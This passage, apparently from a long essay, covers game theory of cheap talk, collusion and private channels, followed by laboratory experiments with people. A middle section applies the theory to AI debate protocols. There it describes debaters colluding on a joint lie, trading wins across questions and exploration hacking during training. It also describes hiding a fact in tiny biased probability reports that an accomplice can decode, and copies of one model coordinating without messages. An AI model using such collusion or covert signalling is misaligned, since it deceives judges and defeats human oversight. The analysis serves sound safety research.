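Real players may not agree to call off a punishment, because the victim may doubt that someone who has just cheated will behave better after being forgiven. Farrell and Maskin assume that a new agreement completely replaces the old one. They also describe work by de Marzo in which any player can insist on returning to the original plan, so harsher threats can survive renegotiation. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, the opportunity to renegotiate made collusion easier, contrary to some of the theory.

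### Punishment by a group

With two players, the victim of a breach punishes it. In a larger group, the victim may need help, and the helpers have to hear what happened. Suppose a contractor works for three clients in turn, one each month. She earns 3 for a sound job and 5 for a shoddy one, which the client discovers only afterwards. If a client turns her away, she earns 1 elsewhere. If only the cheated client refuses to hire her again, she loses 2 every third month, so she works honestly only if her discount factor $\delta$ satisfies $\delta^3 \ge 1/2$, or $\delta$ is at least about 0.79. If the cheated client warns the other two and they also refuse, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough.

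A warning about a player who deviates has to reach the people who can punish her, but it doesn't have to be public. Aoyagi (2005) lets players report privately to a mediator, who tells them what to do. In Laclau (2012), *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, players on a network interact only with their neighbours and see only their own payoffs, but they can send public or private messages. A folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours. If two do, their neighbours may be unable to tell which of them deviated. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, show that cooperation is impossible in very large groups if the noise in what players observe is independent and the information that monitoring can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate.

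People who hear a warning may still prefer to ignore it. Suppose the contractor's discount factor is 0.7, and clients 2 and 3 would rather hire her than anyone else as long as she works honestly for them. After cheating client 1, she proposes that they both keep hiring her unless she cheats one of them. Client 1 can't prevent this deal, even if he hears the whole discussion. Clients 2 and 3 can trust her because cheating either of them would gain her 2 and cost her at least 2.5 in lost work from both. Client 1's refusal alone costs her only about 1, so cheating him has paid off.

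She couldn't make the same deal with client 2 alone, because his job every third month would not be enough to keep her honest. If her discount factor were 0.6, even the deal with both clients would fail because she would cheat client 3, so the fear of losing all three clients would keep her honest with everyone. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit three or more players, because a smaller coalition may renegotiate without the rest.

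A private channel between two players does more damage when punishment depends on their reports. In the scheme of fines, A and B can agree to undercut C together and not report each other. C's reports then make A pay B and B pay A, and the payments cancel out on average. Neither A nor B gains by reporting the other, because a firm's own report never changes what it pays or receives. B and C could instead agree to accuse A falsely, and each would collect 1.5 from A each time.

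Both schemes work best if the third firm, C, doesn't know about the channel. If C knows that A and B confer, it has to treat them as a single firm. The three firms then have the same problem as two firms, where a fine either rewards the accuser or is wasted.

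## What the theory says about AI debaters and instructions to coordinate

The firms, jurors and engineers in the earlier examples had their own interests, but the designer of a debate between AI systems can choose what to reward each system for. Most designers have made two debaters strict opponents, hoping that each will expose the other's errors to a judge who knows much less than either.

### A contest before a weaker judge

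*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Neither has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer.

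Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. One debater gives a total, along with separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds one number is left. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that number is prime.

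Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For real systems, they conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

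### Lies that nobody can locate

The debate about primes works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that a debater claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but finding a factor could take far more computing power than either has. The opponent can only guess which range contains one, and will usually guess wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

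The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The debater with the correct answer then has a strategy that guarantees it a minimum chance of winning, whatever its opponent does. But a complete argument may be very long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The further off the probability is, the larger the prover's reward. Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither side can find it.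 The estimator can reject the overall argument and still give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a false claim the same way in the next round, the estimate is probably off by only one.

This protocol guarantees honesty in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. When the prover commits first, it answers nearly all questions correctly, but only on average over the questions it might face. The guarantee requires that the prover can answer the smaller claims and that its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely change the conclusion. The 2025 version's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version corrects this.

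*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the prover is wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so an opponent that doesn't know where the errors are can pick a paper at random and find one about a quarter of the time. If the prover had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, there might be only one error to find. The rules therefore let the opponent win at once by showing that the argument is this fragile.

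The debate then moves to the chosen paper, which the prover may have to defend with another set of claims. With three such levels and a one in four chance of finding an error at each, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64. Running 300 debates exposes it about 99 per cent of the time, while checking every branch would take nearly a million judgments. Apart from the small chance that a false claim survives every debate, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. However, a true claim also loses if the only arguments for it are fragile.

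| Protocol | What the theory guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Correct answers under optimal play; honesty in Nash equilibrium is a hope | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A strategy for the correct side that works against any opponent | The debaters write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Correct answers on average, in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover | A stable argument whose parts the prover can answer |
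| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Honesty is dominant for both sides on every question | An argument that is not too fragile |

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say that a developer who relies on debate would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium. A debater might avoid trying an argument that would win, so that training doesn't reinforce it. They call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. One check they suggest is to train one debater further while the other stays fixed. The same check could help detect collusion, because a debater that had been holding back against its opponent would have room to win more often.

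### What opponents can gain in private

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the two debaters' expected payoffs always add up to 1. A side channel therefore can't make both better off, whether they exchange private promises, toss a secret coin or follow a mediator, because any deal that helps one must hurt the other. Dominant strategies alone would not rule out a deal that helps both. Low effort is dominant for Susan and Roberto in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet both would gain from a deal they could enforce.

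The debaters' payoffs, however, don't include the judge's interests. If both debaters give the same wrong answer, each still wins half the time, just as if both had told the truth. They avoid this deal only because either could win more often by switching to the truth. Even a small shared benefit outside the score would make both prefer the joint lie, though they might not trust each other to stick to it.

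*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to collaborate in ways that reduce accuracy. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues that competition can reward fake evidence and overconfident claims. Its protocol makes debate non-zero-sum so that debaters fill gaps in each other's evidence and point out weaknesses on both sides. This may help honest debaters, but it removes the protection against collusion that zero-sum rewards provide.

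Debaters may also trade wins across questions. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play, because a series of zero-sum games is still zero-sum. That is true if the debaters agree on how much each question is worth. Suppose one values a win on question 1 at 10 and on question 2 at 1, while the other has the opposite values. With even chances on both questions, each expects 5.5. If each deliberately loses the question it cares less about, each gets 10. Like the engineer and the accountant who traded lies, each is tempted to cheat, because winning both questions is worth 11. A long enough series of debates could remove that temptation.

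### One debater too many

With a third debater, two can team up against one, as A and B did against C. Adding a debater can also change the result when nobody makes a deal. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models $n$ debaters who know which of two answers is correct. They commit to an answer one after another, each having heard the earlier ones, and then present evidence. The judge adds up the evidence without considering why the debaters selected it, so the answer with more supporters wins. In a tie, the answer that is easier to argue for wins. The debaters who gave the winning answer have equal chances of a prize, and all debaters also care very slightly whether the judge is right.

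Suppose the truth is easier to argue for, but two debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. If the first gives the wrong answer, the second can give the right one, win the tie and take the whole prize. The first therefore gives the right answer, and so does the second. Both would rather give the wrong answer together, but the second would break any agreement to do so.

With three debaters, a tie is impossible. If the first two disagree, the third has a 50% chance of the prize whichever answer it gives, so it gives the wrong one. If the first debater gives the right answer, the second can therefore give the wrong one and count on the third to agree with it. Knowing this, the first debater starts with the wrong answer, and the others follow.

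In general, an even number of debaters all give the answer that is easier to argue for, while an odd number all give the answer they want the judge to choose. If the truth is harder to argue for but the debaters slightly want the judge to be right, an odd number tell the truth and an even number lie. These are subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning each debater's plan is its best choice after any earlier answers. The result shows that adding debaters does not always make the debate more truthful, but it depends on having only two answers, a fixed speaking order and a naive judge, so it is a poor basis for choosing how many debaters to use.

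### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

Two opponents may reach the right verdict and still pursue another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Several true arguments would be enough, but by choosing those that point to neglected maintenance, the debater can also influence whom the judge blames. The opponent has no false statement to attack and, if the score depends only on the verdict, no reason to object to which arguments were chosen.

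In the formal model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any that are too far from the truth. The debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. Each shift is too small to lose a challenge, but together they can reveal the fact. The reports are like tosses of a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time if the fact is true and 49 per cent if it is false. An observer learns almost nothing from one toss, but after 10,000 tosses, a guess based on the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

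An accomplice who knew the code could read such a message in an open transcript, so closing every private channel would not stop it. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a steady drift across many reports. Covering more reports allows this check to detect a smaller drift but gives the judge more work.

### Provers who can and cannot talk

A judge can also keep speakers apart, as detectives do with suspects. Suppose two systems with the same interest, called provers, claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. The map has four countries, each bordering the other three, so the claim is false. The judge privately asks each prover for the colour of one country. Half the time the judge asks both about the same country and expects the same colour, and otherwise asks about two neighbours and expects different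 colours.

The provers can agree on a colouring beforehand, but at least one of the six borders will be wrong. The judge catches them at least one time in 12, so they have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds. But if they can talk after hearing their questions, they always pass, because they only need to find out whether the judge has asked them about the same country.

In complexity theory, a single prover can convince a judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, and two isolated provers can do so for any question in NEXP, which covers problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. If the two provers can talk freely during questioning, the judge can learn no more from them than from one.

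Opposed debaters can settle questions in PSPACE on an open channel, and Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, again assuming unlimited computing power. A debater can question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so the copy can't adjust its answers to fit what the opponent has said since. A private channel between the copy and the original would remove this advantage. Isolation therefore protects the judge against messages sent during questioning, even if the provers planned together beforehand. It is less clear how far such results apply to people. Li and colleagues doubt that the methods behind the single-prover result can be adapted to human judges, because nobody can read the "code" of human judgment.

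### What an instruction to coordinate changes

An operator's instruction to coordinate may change what the agents want. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, model such an agent as maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{task}+\lambda\times\text{coalition aim}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the agent cares only about its assigned task, and at $\lambda=1$ only about the coalition's aim. Suppose two debaters can either tell the truth or defend the same lie. The task is to win, and the coalition's aim is to make the judge accept the lie. If only one debater lies, the truthful one wins 90 per cent of the time.

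| This debater | The other debater | This debater's chance of winning | Chance that the judge accepts the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truth | Lie | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lie | Truth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lie | Lie | 0.5 | 1 |

If $\lambda$ is below about 0.31, each debater does best to tell the truth whatever the other does. Both would still prefer the joint lie if $\lambda$ is above 0, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma, so private promises should not help. If $\lambda$ is above 0.8, each does best to lie whatever the other does, and they don't need to talk.

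Between those values, each debater does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A promise to lie is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a debater that plans to tell the truth also does better if its opponent lies. Aumann raised the same problem about the Stag Hunt. At $\lambda=0.5$, a debater should lie if it thinks the other is at least 37.5 per cent likely to lie. Seeing that the operator has given both debaters the same instruction might make it that confident, even if a private promise would not.

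The operator can't set $\lambda$ directly. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish the value specified in the prompt from the value implied by the agents' behaviour. They call it unprompted collusion when the prompt specifies 0 but the behaviour implies a positive value. Agents prompted to collude may also plan to do so and then fail to act on the plan.

An instruction can also leave the agents' aims unchanged and work like a mediator's private recommendation. Two allies who must match each other's choices to succeed against an opponent would follow it, because neither can succeed alone. But if an operator told two debaters to lie and they cared only about winning, neither would obey, because either could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 by telling the truth while the other lied. An experimenter can test whether an instruction has changed the agents' aims by setting up the task so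 that they do worse if they follow it. Agents whose aims have changed will accept some loss on the task, while agents that treat the instruction as a recommendation will ignore it once they can do better by disobeying.

Agents that share a prompt or the same weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) may coordinate without sending any messages. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the two debaters are copies of one model. If two copies always make the same choice, they either both tell the truth or both lie, and each wins half the time either way. Any $\lambda$ above 0 then favours the lie, so the threshold falls from 0.31 to 0.

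Whether an agent should reason this way is disputed, because ordinary equilibrium analysis treats the other player's choice as fixed. Copies don't always behave alike, since they see different parts of the debate and often choose their words partly at random. When they differ, training that rewards the winner can still favour the truth. Sharing a model with an opponent can also be a disadvantage. If A, B and C all run on the same model, C may be able to work out what A and B will argue, unless their prompt contains something that C doesn't know.

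### Whether designers can prevent collusion

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering AI systems, even ones far more capable than people, and could then use these systems to work on AI safety. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument.

The case for this view starts from the designer's control over which systems take part and what they know. The designer can use differently trained systems as proposers, critics and testers, limit the messages between them, and question each one when it has no memory of earlier exchanges. The designer can also rerun a system from a saved state to see whether its answers change, and reward any system that reports a flaw. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw, there is a 90 per cent chance that neither reports it. With 20 such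 systems, the chance that none reports it falls to 36 per cent.

Critics reply that very capable systems may find a way to cooperate that the designer didn't foresee. They can gain from a deal without sharing a goal, as long as their goals are not exactly opposed. Copies are a particular worry, because if the 20 systems always act alike, they all stay silent 95 per cent of the time and the extra 19 add no protection. Systems that run on the internet are also hard to isolate, and models trained on much the same text share a lot of knowledge.

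Defenders of Drexler's argument answer that they claim only that some safe arrangements exist, so an example of an unsafe one doesn't refute them. Designers can count copies as a single source and choose more varied systems. This is fair, but designers then need evidence that the systems are independent, which is hard to get if the systems can hide their cooperation. The argument is weak when applied to debate between two copies of one model, which lacks both the large number and the variety of systems and depends entirely on the opposition between the debaters. Some people who accept the argument for large, varied groups expect two unconstrained debaters to collude as they become more capable.

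### Predictions for AI participants

If AI participants behave as the models assume, experiments should find the following:

1. Open talk before play improves coordination when the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener, as in the simpler Stag Hunt. If Aumann is right, it helps less in his version. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't change either side's average payoff.
2. When defection is dominant and the game is played once, talk doesn't increase cooperation, and a promise to cooperate doesn't make cooperation more likely.
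3. A private channel helps allies who must match their choices against an opponent. In the A, B and C game, it doubles the success rate they can guarantee. It doesn't help two debaters who care only about beating each other.
4. Allies keep that advantage when the opponent learns that the channel exists but can't read it. Speakers who use a private channel to agree on a false report lose influence once the judge knows that they have conferred.
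5. Cooperation in a repeated game increases with the weight the players give to the future. In the price game, it fails from the start if the players know which round is the last.
6. When committee members are unsure of one another's standards, they share private information less honestly before a unanimous vote than before a majority vote. In a jury of three, a bloc of two that settles disagreements by coin toss makes majority decisions less accurate.
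7. Agents follow an instruction to coordinate at some cost to their assigned task if it has changed their aims. If they treat it as a recommendation, they stop following it once disobeying pays.
8. If coordination comes from shared weights or prompts, it continues after the operator closes the private channel. It weakens when the operator replaces one of the agents with a different model or gives the agents different prompts.

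## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have tested many of these predictions on people. In a typical experiment, students play a standard game for money with anonymous partners. The experimenter sets the payoffs and decides who can talk to whom, so comparing groups with different communication channels shows how talking affects play.

### Promises to hunt stag

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs play a version of the simpler Stag Hunt. A hare was worth 800 points whatever the other player did, a shared stag was worth 1,000 to each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. One player, both players or neither could announce a choice beforehand.

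Charness tested Aumann's objection with 252 people in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about $10 each. In his Stag Hunts, two players who both hunted stag got 90 each. A player who hunted hare got 80 if the other hunted stag and 70 if the other also hunted hare, so she wanted the other to hunt stag whatever she planned to do herself. In some sessions, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, and the other then read it.

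| Game | Messages | Pairs in which both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler Stag Hunt (last 11 of 22 rounds) | None | 0% |
| | From one player | 53% |
| | From both players | 90% |
| Stag Hunts like Aumann's | None | 16% |
| | From one player, before she chose | 86% |
| | From one player, after she chose | 38% |

Talk helped in both the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In the stag hunt, announcements from both players worked better than an announcement from one, probably because a player who alone says "stag" can't be sure the listener trusts her. In the battle of the sexes, simultaneous announcements can clash, and *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) found that messages from one player worked best.

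In Barcelona, 95 per cent of the slips announced stag, and each player then hunted stag about 94 per cent of the time, contrary to Aumann's prediction that the slips would make no difference. Charness also varied the payoff to a lone stag hunter, from 50 down to 0. Lowering it raised how confident a player needed to be that the other would hunt stag, from 2/3 to 7/8, yet the share of pairs in which both hunted stag stayed between 84 and 88 per cent.

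Whether the sender wrote the message before or after choosing mattered more, as Farrell had suspected. Six groups of six people played a version in which the sender had to choose first. Two groups hunted stag almost all the time, two soon settled on hare, and two were still divided after ten rounds. If each group counts as one observation, these results are statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

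Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma to check whether people felt bound by what they had written. The sender promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games, but senders kept only 7 of those promises, and both players cooperated in just two games. This fits the prediction that talk doesn't produce cooperation when defection is the dominant strategy.

Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. They let both players send messages by computer. After both had announced stag, players hunted it 96 per cent of the time in the simpler game but only 50 per cent of the time in one like Aumann's. The two games required similar confidence that the other player would hunt stag (4/5 and 7/8), so the motive to mislead is the more likely explanation for the difference. Messages still raised the share of stag choices in the second game from 19 to 42 per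 cent. When Charness used the same payoffs in Barcelona with one-way messages on paper, both players hunted stag in 84 per cent of pairs.

He suggests that two-way messages may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more credible than a message on a screen, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of one another. His experiment can't show which explanation is right. A motive to mislead seems able to weaken promises, but they still had some value in both laboratories. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with information about what a partner did in the previous round. Messages helped more than this information in games where the incentives made them credible, and less in games where the incentives didn't.

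### Coordination in groups of nine

It is harder to coordinate in a larger group, because one doubtful member can spoil the result for everyone. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested this in 28 sessions of nine students each. In every round, each player chose a number from 1 to 7. In the Minimum game, a player's earnings in dollars were

$$0.60 + 0.20\times\text{lowest number in the group} - 0.10\times\text{own number}.$$

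If all nine players choose 7, each earns $1.30. If one of them chooses 1 instead, that player earns $0.70 and the other eight earn only $0.10 each. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. In the Median game, earnings depended on the middle choice instead of the lowest, so a single low choice did not reduce the other players' earnings.

In the sessions with messages, all nine players announced a number at the same time before each of the eight rounds, and everyone saw how many players had announced each number. Blume and Ortmann counted a session as successful if most players were choosing 7 by the end. In the Median game, seven of eight sessions with messages succeeded, compared with two of eight without. In the Minimum game, six of eight succeeded with messages and none of four without.

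In the Minimum game, about 80 per cent of players aimed high in the first round, choosing 7, whether or not they could send messages. But in three of the four sessions without messages, someone chose 1, and the others quickly lowered their numbers. Messages seem to have helped mainly by preventing or repairing such collapses.

Aumann's objection applies to the Minimum game, since a player never does worse when the others choose higher numbers and so has reason to say "7" whatever she plans to do. Yet 86 per cent of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. Of the two sessions that failed, one fell to 1 and the other settled around 4 and 5, while many players kept announcing 7 and choosing less. Talk could also leave people worse off. In one Minimum session with messages, players earned $3.90 on average, less than in any session without messages, while in another every player earned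 the maximum of $10.40.

Comparisons between the two games need some care, because Blume and Ortmann ran the Median sessions at a small college in Maine and the Minimum sessions at a university in Pittsburgh. Comparisons within each game, between sessions with and without messages, don't have this problem.

### Advice from biased speakers

Speakers who know a fact and want to push the listener's decision in one direction reveal more than Crawford and Sobel's model allows. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners relied more on their messages, than in the most informative equilibrium. Average earnings were still close to the model's prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern among Taiwanese participants, including in a simplified game with only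 three possible facts.

The model does better at predicting when talk becomes less informative. According to *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, 25 years of experiments confirm that people convey less as their interests diverge. But speakers report an inflated figure instead of choosing among a few broad ranges, like the flood-wall engineer's "low", "middle" and "high". A listener who knows how much they usually add can therefore work out the truth. This habit can't be an equilibrium, but it can last throughout an experiment.

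Whether a second speaker helps depends on what the speakers disagree about. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea of asking each speaker about a different part of the decision. The truth had two parts, each with two possible values, and neither speaker's interests matched the listener's overall. Listeners could learn more from two speakers than from one, as Battaglini predicted. How much they learned depended on whether each speaker shared the listener's interest on one part, and on how many messages the speakers could choose from.

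Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two speakers compete over a single number, with a listener who didn't know either speaker's bias. Both speakers exaggerated more and more as the session went on, until communication broke down. The contrast with Lai and colleagues' results fits the theoretical prediction that two questions are easier for a judge than one. However, the hidden biases may also have contributed to the breakdown, since a listener can't correct for a bias she doesn't know.

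### Two allies against a third player

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, designed an experiment to separate Nash play from coalition-proof play in which choices are linked. They used the pennies version of the game, in which A and B must match each other while C tries to predict their choice. The three players, called Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same figure, Blue and Red won $7.50 each. Otherwise, White won $15.

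Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to type messages to one another. Each screen had one window for the whole group and a separate window for each of the other two players. White couldn't read Blue and Red's private messages to each other, but the experimenter had told everyone that the private windows existed.

Blue and Red should win at most 25 per cent of the time in a Nash equilibrium, and 50 per cent of the time if they secretly agree on a figure. In 69 groups that each played once, they matched 59 times and won 31 times. Their win rate of 45 per cent is well above 25 per cent and not significantly different from 50 per cent. Blue's and Red's choices were clearly linked to each other, but not to White's.

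The ten failures to match are a problem for the theory, which predicts none. From the transcripts, Moreno and Wooders attribute four to a last-minute proposal to switch figures, which left the partner unsure what to do. In three others, a player chose something other than the agreed figure. One pair spent the whole 15 minutes discussing strategy and never settled on a figure. The secret agreement fits the data well if each player is assumed to choose at random about 16 per cent of the time, but no mixture of the Nash equilibria does, even with an allowance for errors.

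Practice removed most of these errors. Moreno and Wooders ran further sessions in which people played three times, always with new partners. Across the second and third plays, 40 in total, Blue and Red failed to match only once and won 20 times.

One transcript shows how the players used the different channels. Red suggested telling White that they would pick the circle, hoping White would suspect a trick. Blue did so on the open channel. White replied that Blue and Red had an even chance if their choices matched and that he would keep his own choice secret. Blue and Red wavered for several minutes and then agreed on the circle, but Red chose the square, and they lost.

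The results support the claim that a private channel remains useful to allies after their opponent learns about it. But every group had the private windows, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the windows add. The 25 per cent figure for play without them comes from theory. Moreno and Wooders also say that people might find an even split between two choices without much calculation, so a game with a different solution would be a harder test.

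### Committees, bargainers and cartels

Committee members seem more willing to share what they know than the theory requires. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave each member a private clue about which of two answers was right. Members had shared aims in some committees and conflicting aims in others. Committees decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the voting rules led to different decisions, much as the theory of strategic voting predicts. Free discussion made decisions more similar across the rules and improved them under every rule. Members generally spoke to the whole committee and reported their clues truthfully.

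The similar outcomes under the two majority rules fit Gerardi and Yariv's result that talk makes the same outcomes possible under either. The finding also goes beyond their theorem, which doesn't imply that committees will choose the same outcome under both rules. Members' honesty is harder to explain where their aims conflicted, because Coughlan's jurors would have lied in that position.

Private talk can have a very different effect when people are dividing money. Suppose three people divide $30 by majority vote. One of them, picked at random, proposes a division, and if it fails, a proposer is again picked at random. Each person would get $10 on average from starting over, so in the standard model the proposer offers $10 to one person, nothing to the other, and keeps $20. In experiments without talk, proposers usually keep less than the model predicts.

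*Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014) found that proposers kept significantly more when people could talk before the proposal. *Communication in Legislative Bargaining* (Baranski and Kagel, 2015) also found that talk favoured the proposer. The other members compete for a place in the majority by saying how little they would accept. In the example, the two who aren't proposing would do better to hold out together for a larger share, but either can gain by privately offering to take less. Unlike Blue and Red, they are rivals, and a private channel makes it easier for the proposer to play them off against each other.

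Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared experimental markets of two to eight firms with and without chat. Chat raised profits for every number of firms, but most in markets of intermediate size, probably because two firms can often collude without talking, while large groups struggle to sustain collusion even when they can talk. The firms also kept colluding after the experimenters switched off the chat, so closing a channel doesn't necessarily end the agreements people made on it.

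In Cooper and Kühn's two-stage game, players first set prices and then played a second game with better and worse equilibria, so they could punish a cheat by moving to a worse one. Promises to charge a high price helped, though less than credible threats did. When players could only pick messages from a fixed list, they didn't make credible threats, even though the list allowed them to threaten punishment. Experiments with a short list of messages may therefore underestimate the effect of free conversation.

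### Dislike of lying and limited reasoning

One explanation for this honesty is that people dislike lying. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) cites an experiment by Gneezy in which people turned down a profitable choice more often if it involved a lie, even when the effects on everyone's earnings were the same. It also cites evidence from Vanberg that people have some wish to keep their word for its own sake.

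The other explanation is limited reasoning. A speaker who thinks listeners believe whatever they hear exaggerates her claims. A listener who expects this discounts them, a speaker who expects discounting exaggerates more, and so on. In equilibrium this reasoning has no end, and words may lose all meaning. If most people stop after a step or two, the words keep some of their ordinary meaning.

Lafky and colleagues compared the two explanations with 240 students in Hong Kong. In their first task, a speaker saw whether a colour was blue or green and told the listener "blue", "green" or "either". The listener then chose X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the speaker's payoff first.

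| Listener's choice | If the colour is blue | If the colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| **Y** | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| **Z** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If the listener believed her, a speaker who saw green would get 10 by saying so and 30 by saying "blue". In equilibrium, messages therefore carry no information, and the listener chooses the safe option, Z, for a payoff of 50. In the main treatment, listeners earned 57.6 on average. Speakers who saw blue said so 93 per cent of the time. Those who saw green said "either" 53 per cent of the time and "blue" 43 per cent of the time.

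"Either" is the best message for a speaker who sees green and expects listeners to take words literally, because it leads them to choose Z. It also looks like a way to avoid lying. Of the speakers who said "either", 92 per cent had seen green. A listener who knew this could have earned about 74 on average by choosing Y, but about half of listeners chose Z.

To find out why people behaved as they did, the experimenters put most of them in teams of two. Teammates wrote down what they expected the other side to do and which choice they recommended, and the computer carried out the recommendation of one teammate, picked at random. Most truthful messages in the colour game were the best choice given what the speaker expected the other side to do. Each participant also rolled two virtual dice and reported the lower number. Higher reports earned the participant more and affected nobody else. Honesty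 about the dice was a poor predictor of honesty in the games with other people.

Concern for the other side's earnings didn't seem to matter either. Players were no more open in the rounds they knew counted towards their opponents' pay. The main results held among 80 students who played without teammates.

The same people also played a zero-sum matching game in which the speaker first announced a choice. Announcements carried almost no information. Speakers said "H" 64 per cent of the time when they went on to choose H, and 62 per cent when they chose T. Listeners earned 30.6 on average, close to the predicted 30, although neither side played the equilibrium. Speakers chose H 74 per cent of the time, so listeners could have earned about 35 by always choosing T.

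Limited reasoning explains honesty in the colour game better than a dislike of lying does, but people may still dislike lying in other settings. In Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, most people broke a written promise to a stranger when breaking it earned them more. He also cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee in which talking in person made people contribute significantly more in a similar dilemma. A conversation may create obligations that a mark on a slip of paper does not. People therefore don't always fit the prediction that talk never increases cooperation when defection is dominant.

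### The limits of a short session

Most of these sessions lasted between half an hour and two hours, and people typically earned between $5 and $20. Someone who would rather be honest than gain $7.50 might decide differently about a job or a contract worth millions. Anonymity can have the opposite effect, making people less honest in the laboratory than on a real committee, where colleagues usually know who broke a promise. Moreno and Wooders forbade players to identify themselves, because a player who could be recognised afterwards might keep a promise to protect her reputation.

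A short session can also end before people have learned the game. Blue and Red made fewer mistakes with practice, which brought them closer to the prediction. Minozzi and Woon's speakers became less informative with practice, so people's honesty in the first few rounds may not last. Lafky and colleagues gave players only two rounds of each game with other people and no feedback in between, so they measured only what people initially expect.

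The experimenters also always disclosed the private channels, because they normally explain the rules to everyone. A secret channel would mean misleading some players, which experimental economists generally refuse to do. None of these experimenters instructed some players to pursue a joint aim at the expense of their own earnings, so the results provide little evidence about how people would respond to such an instruction.

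## Language models with an open channel

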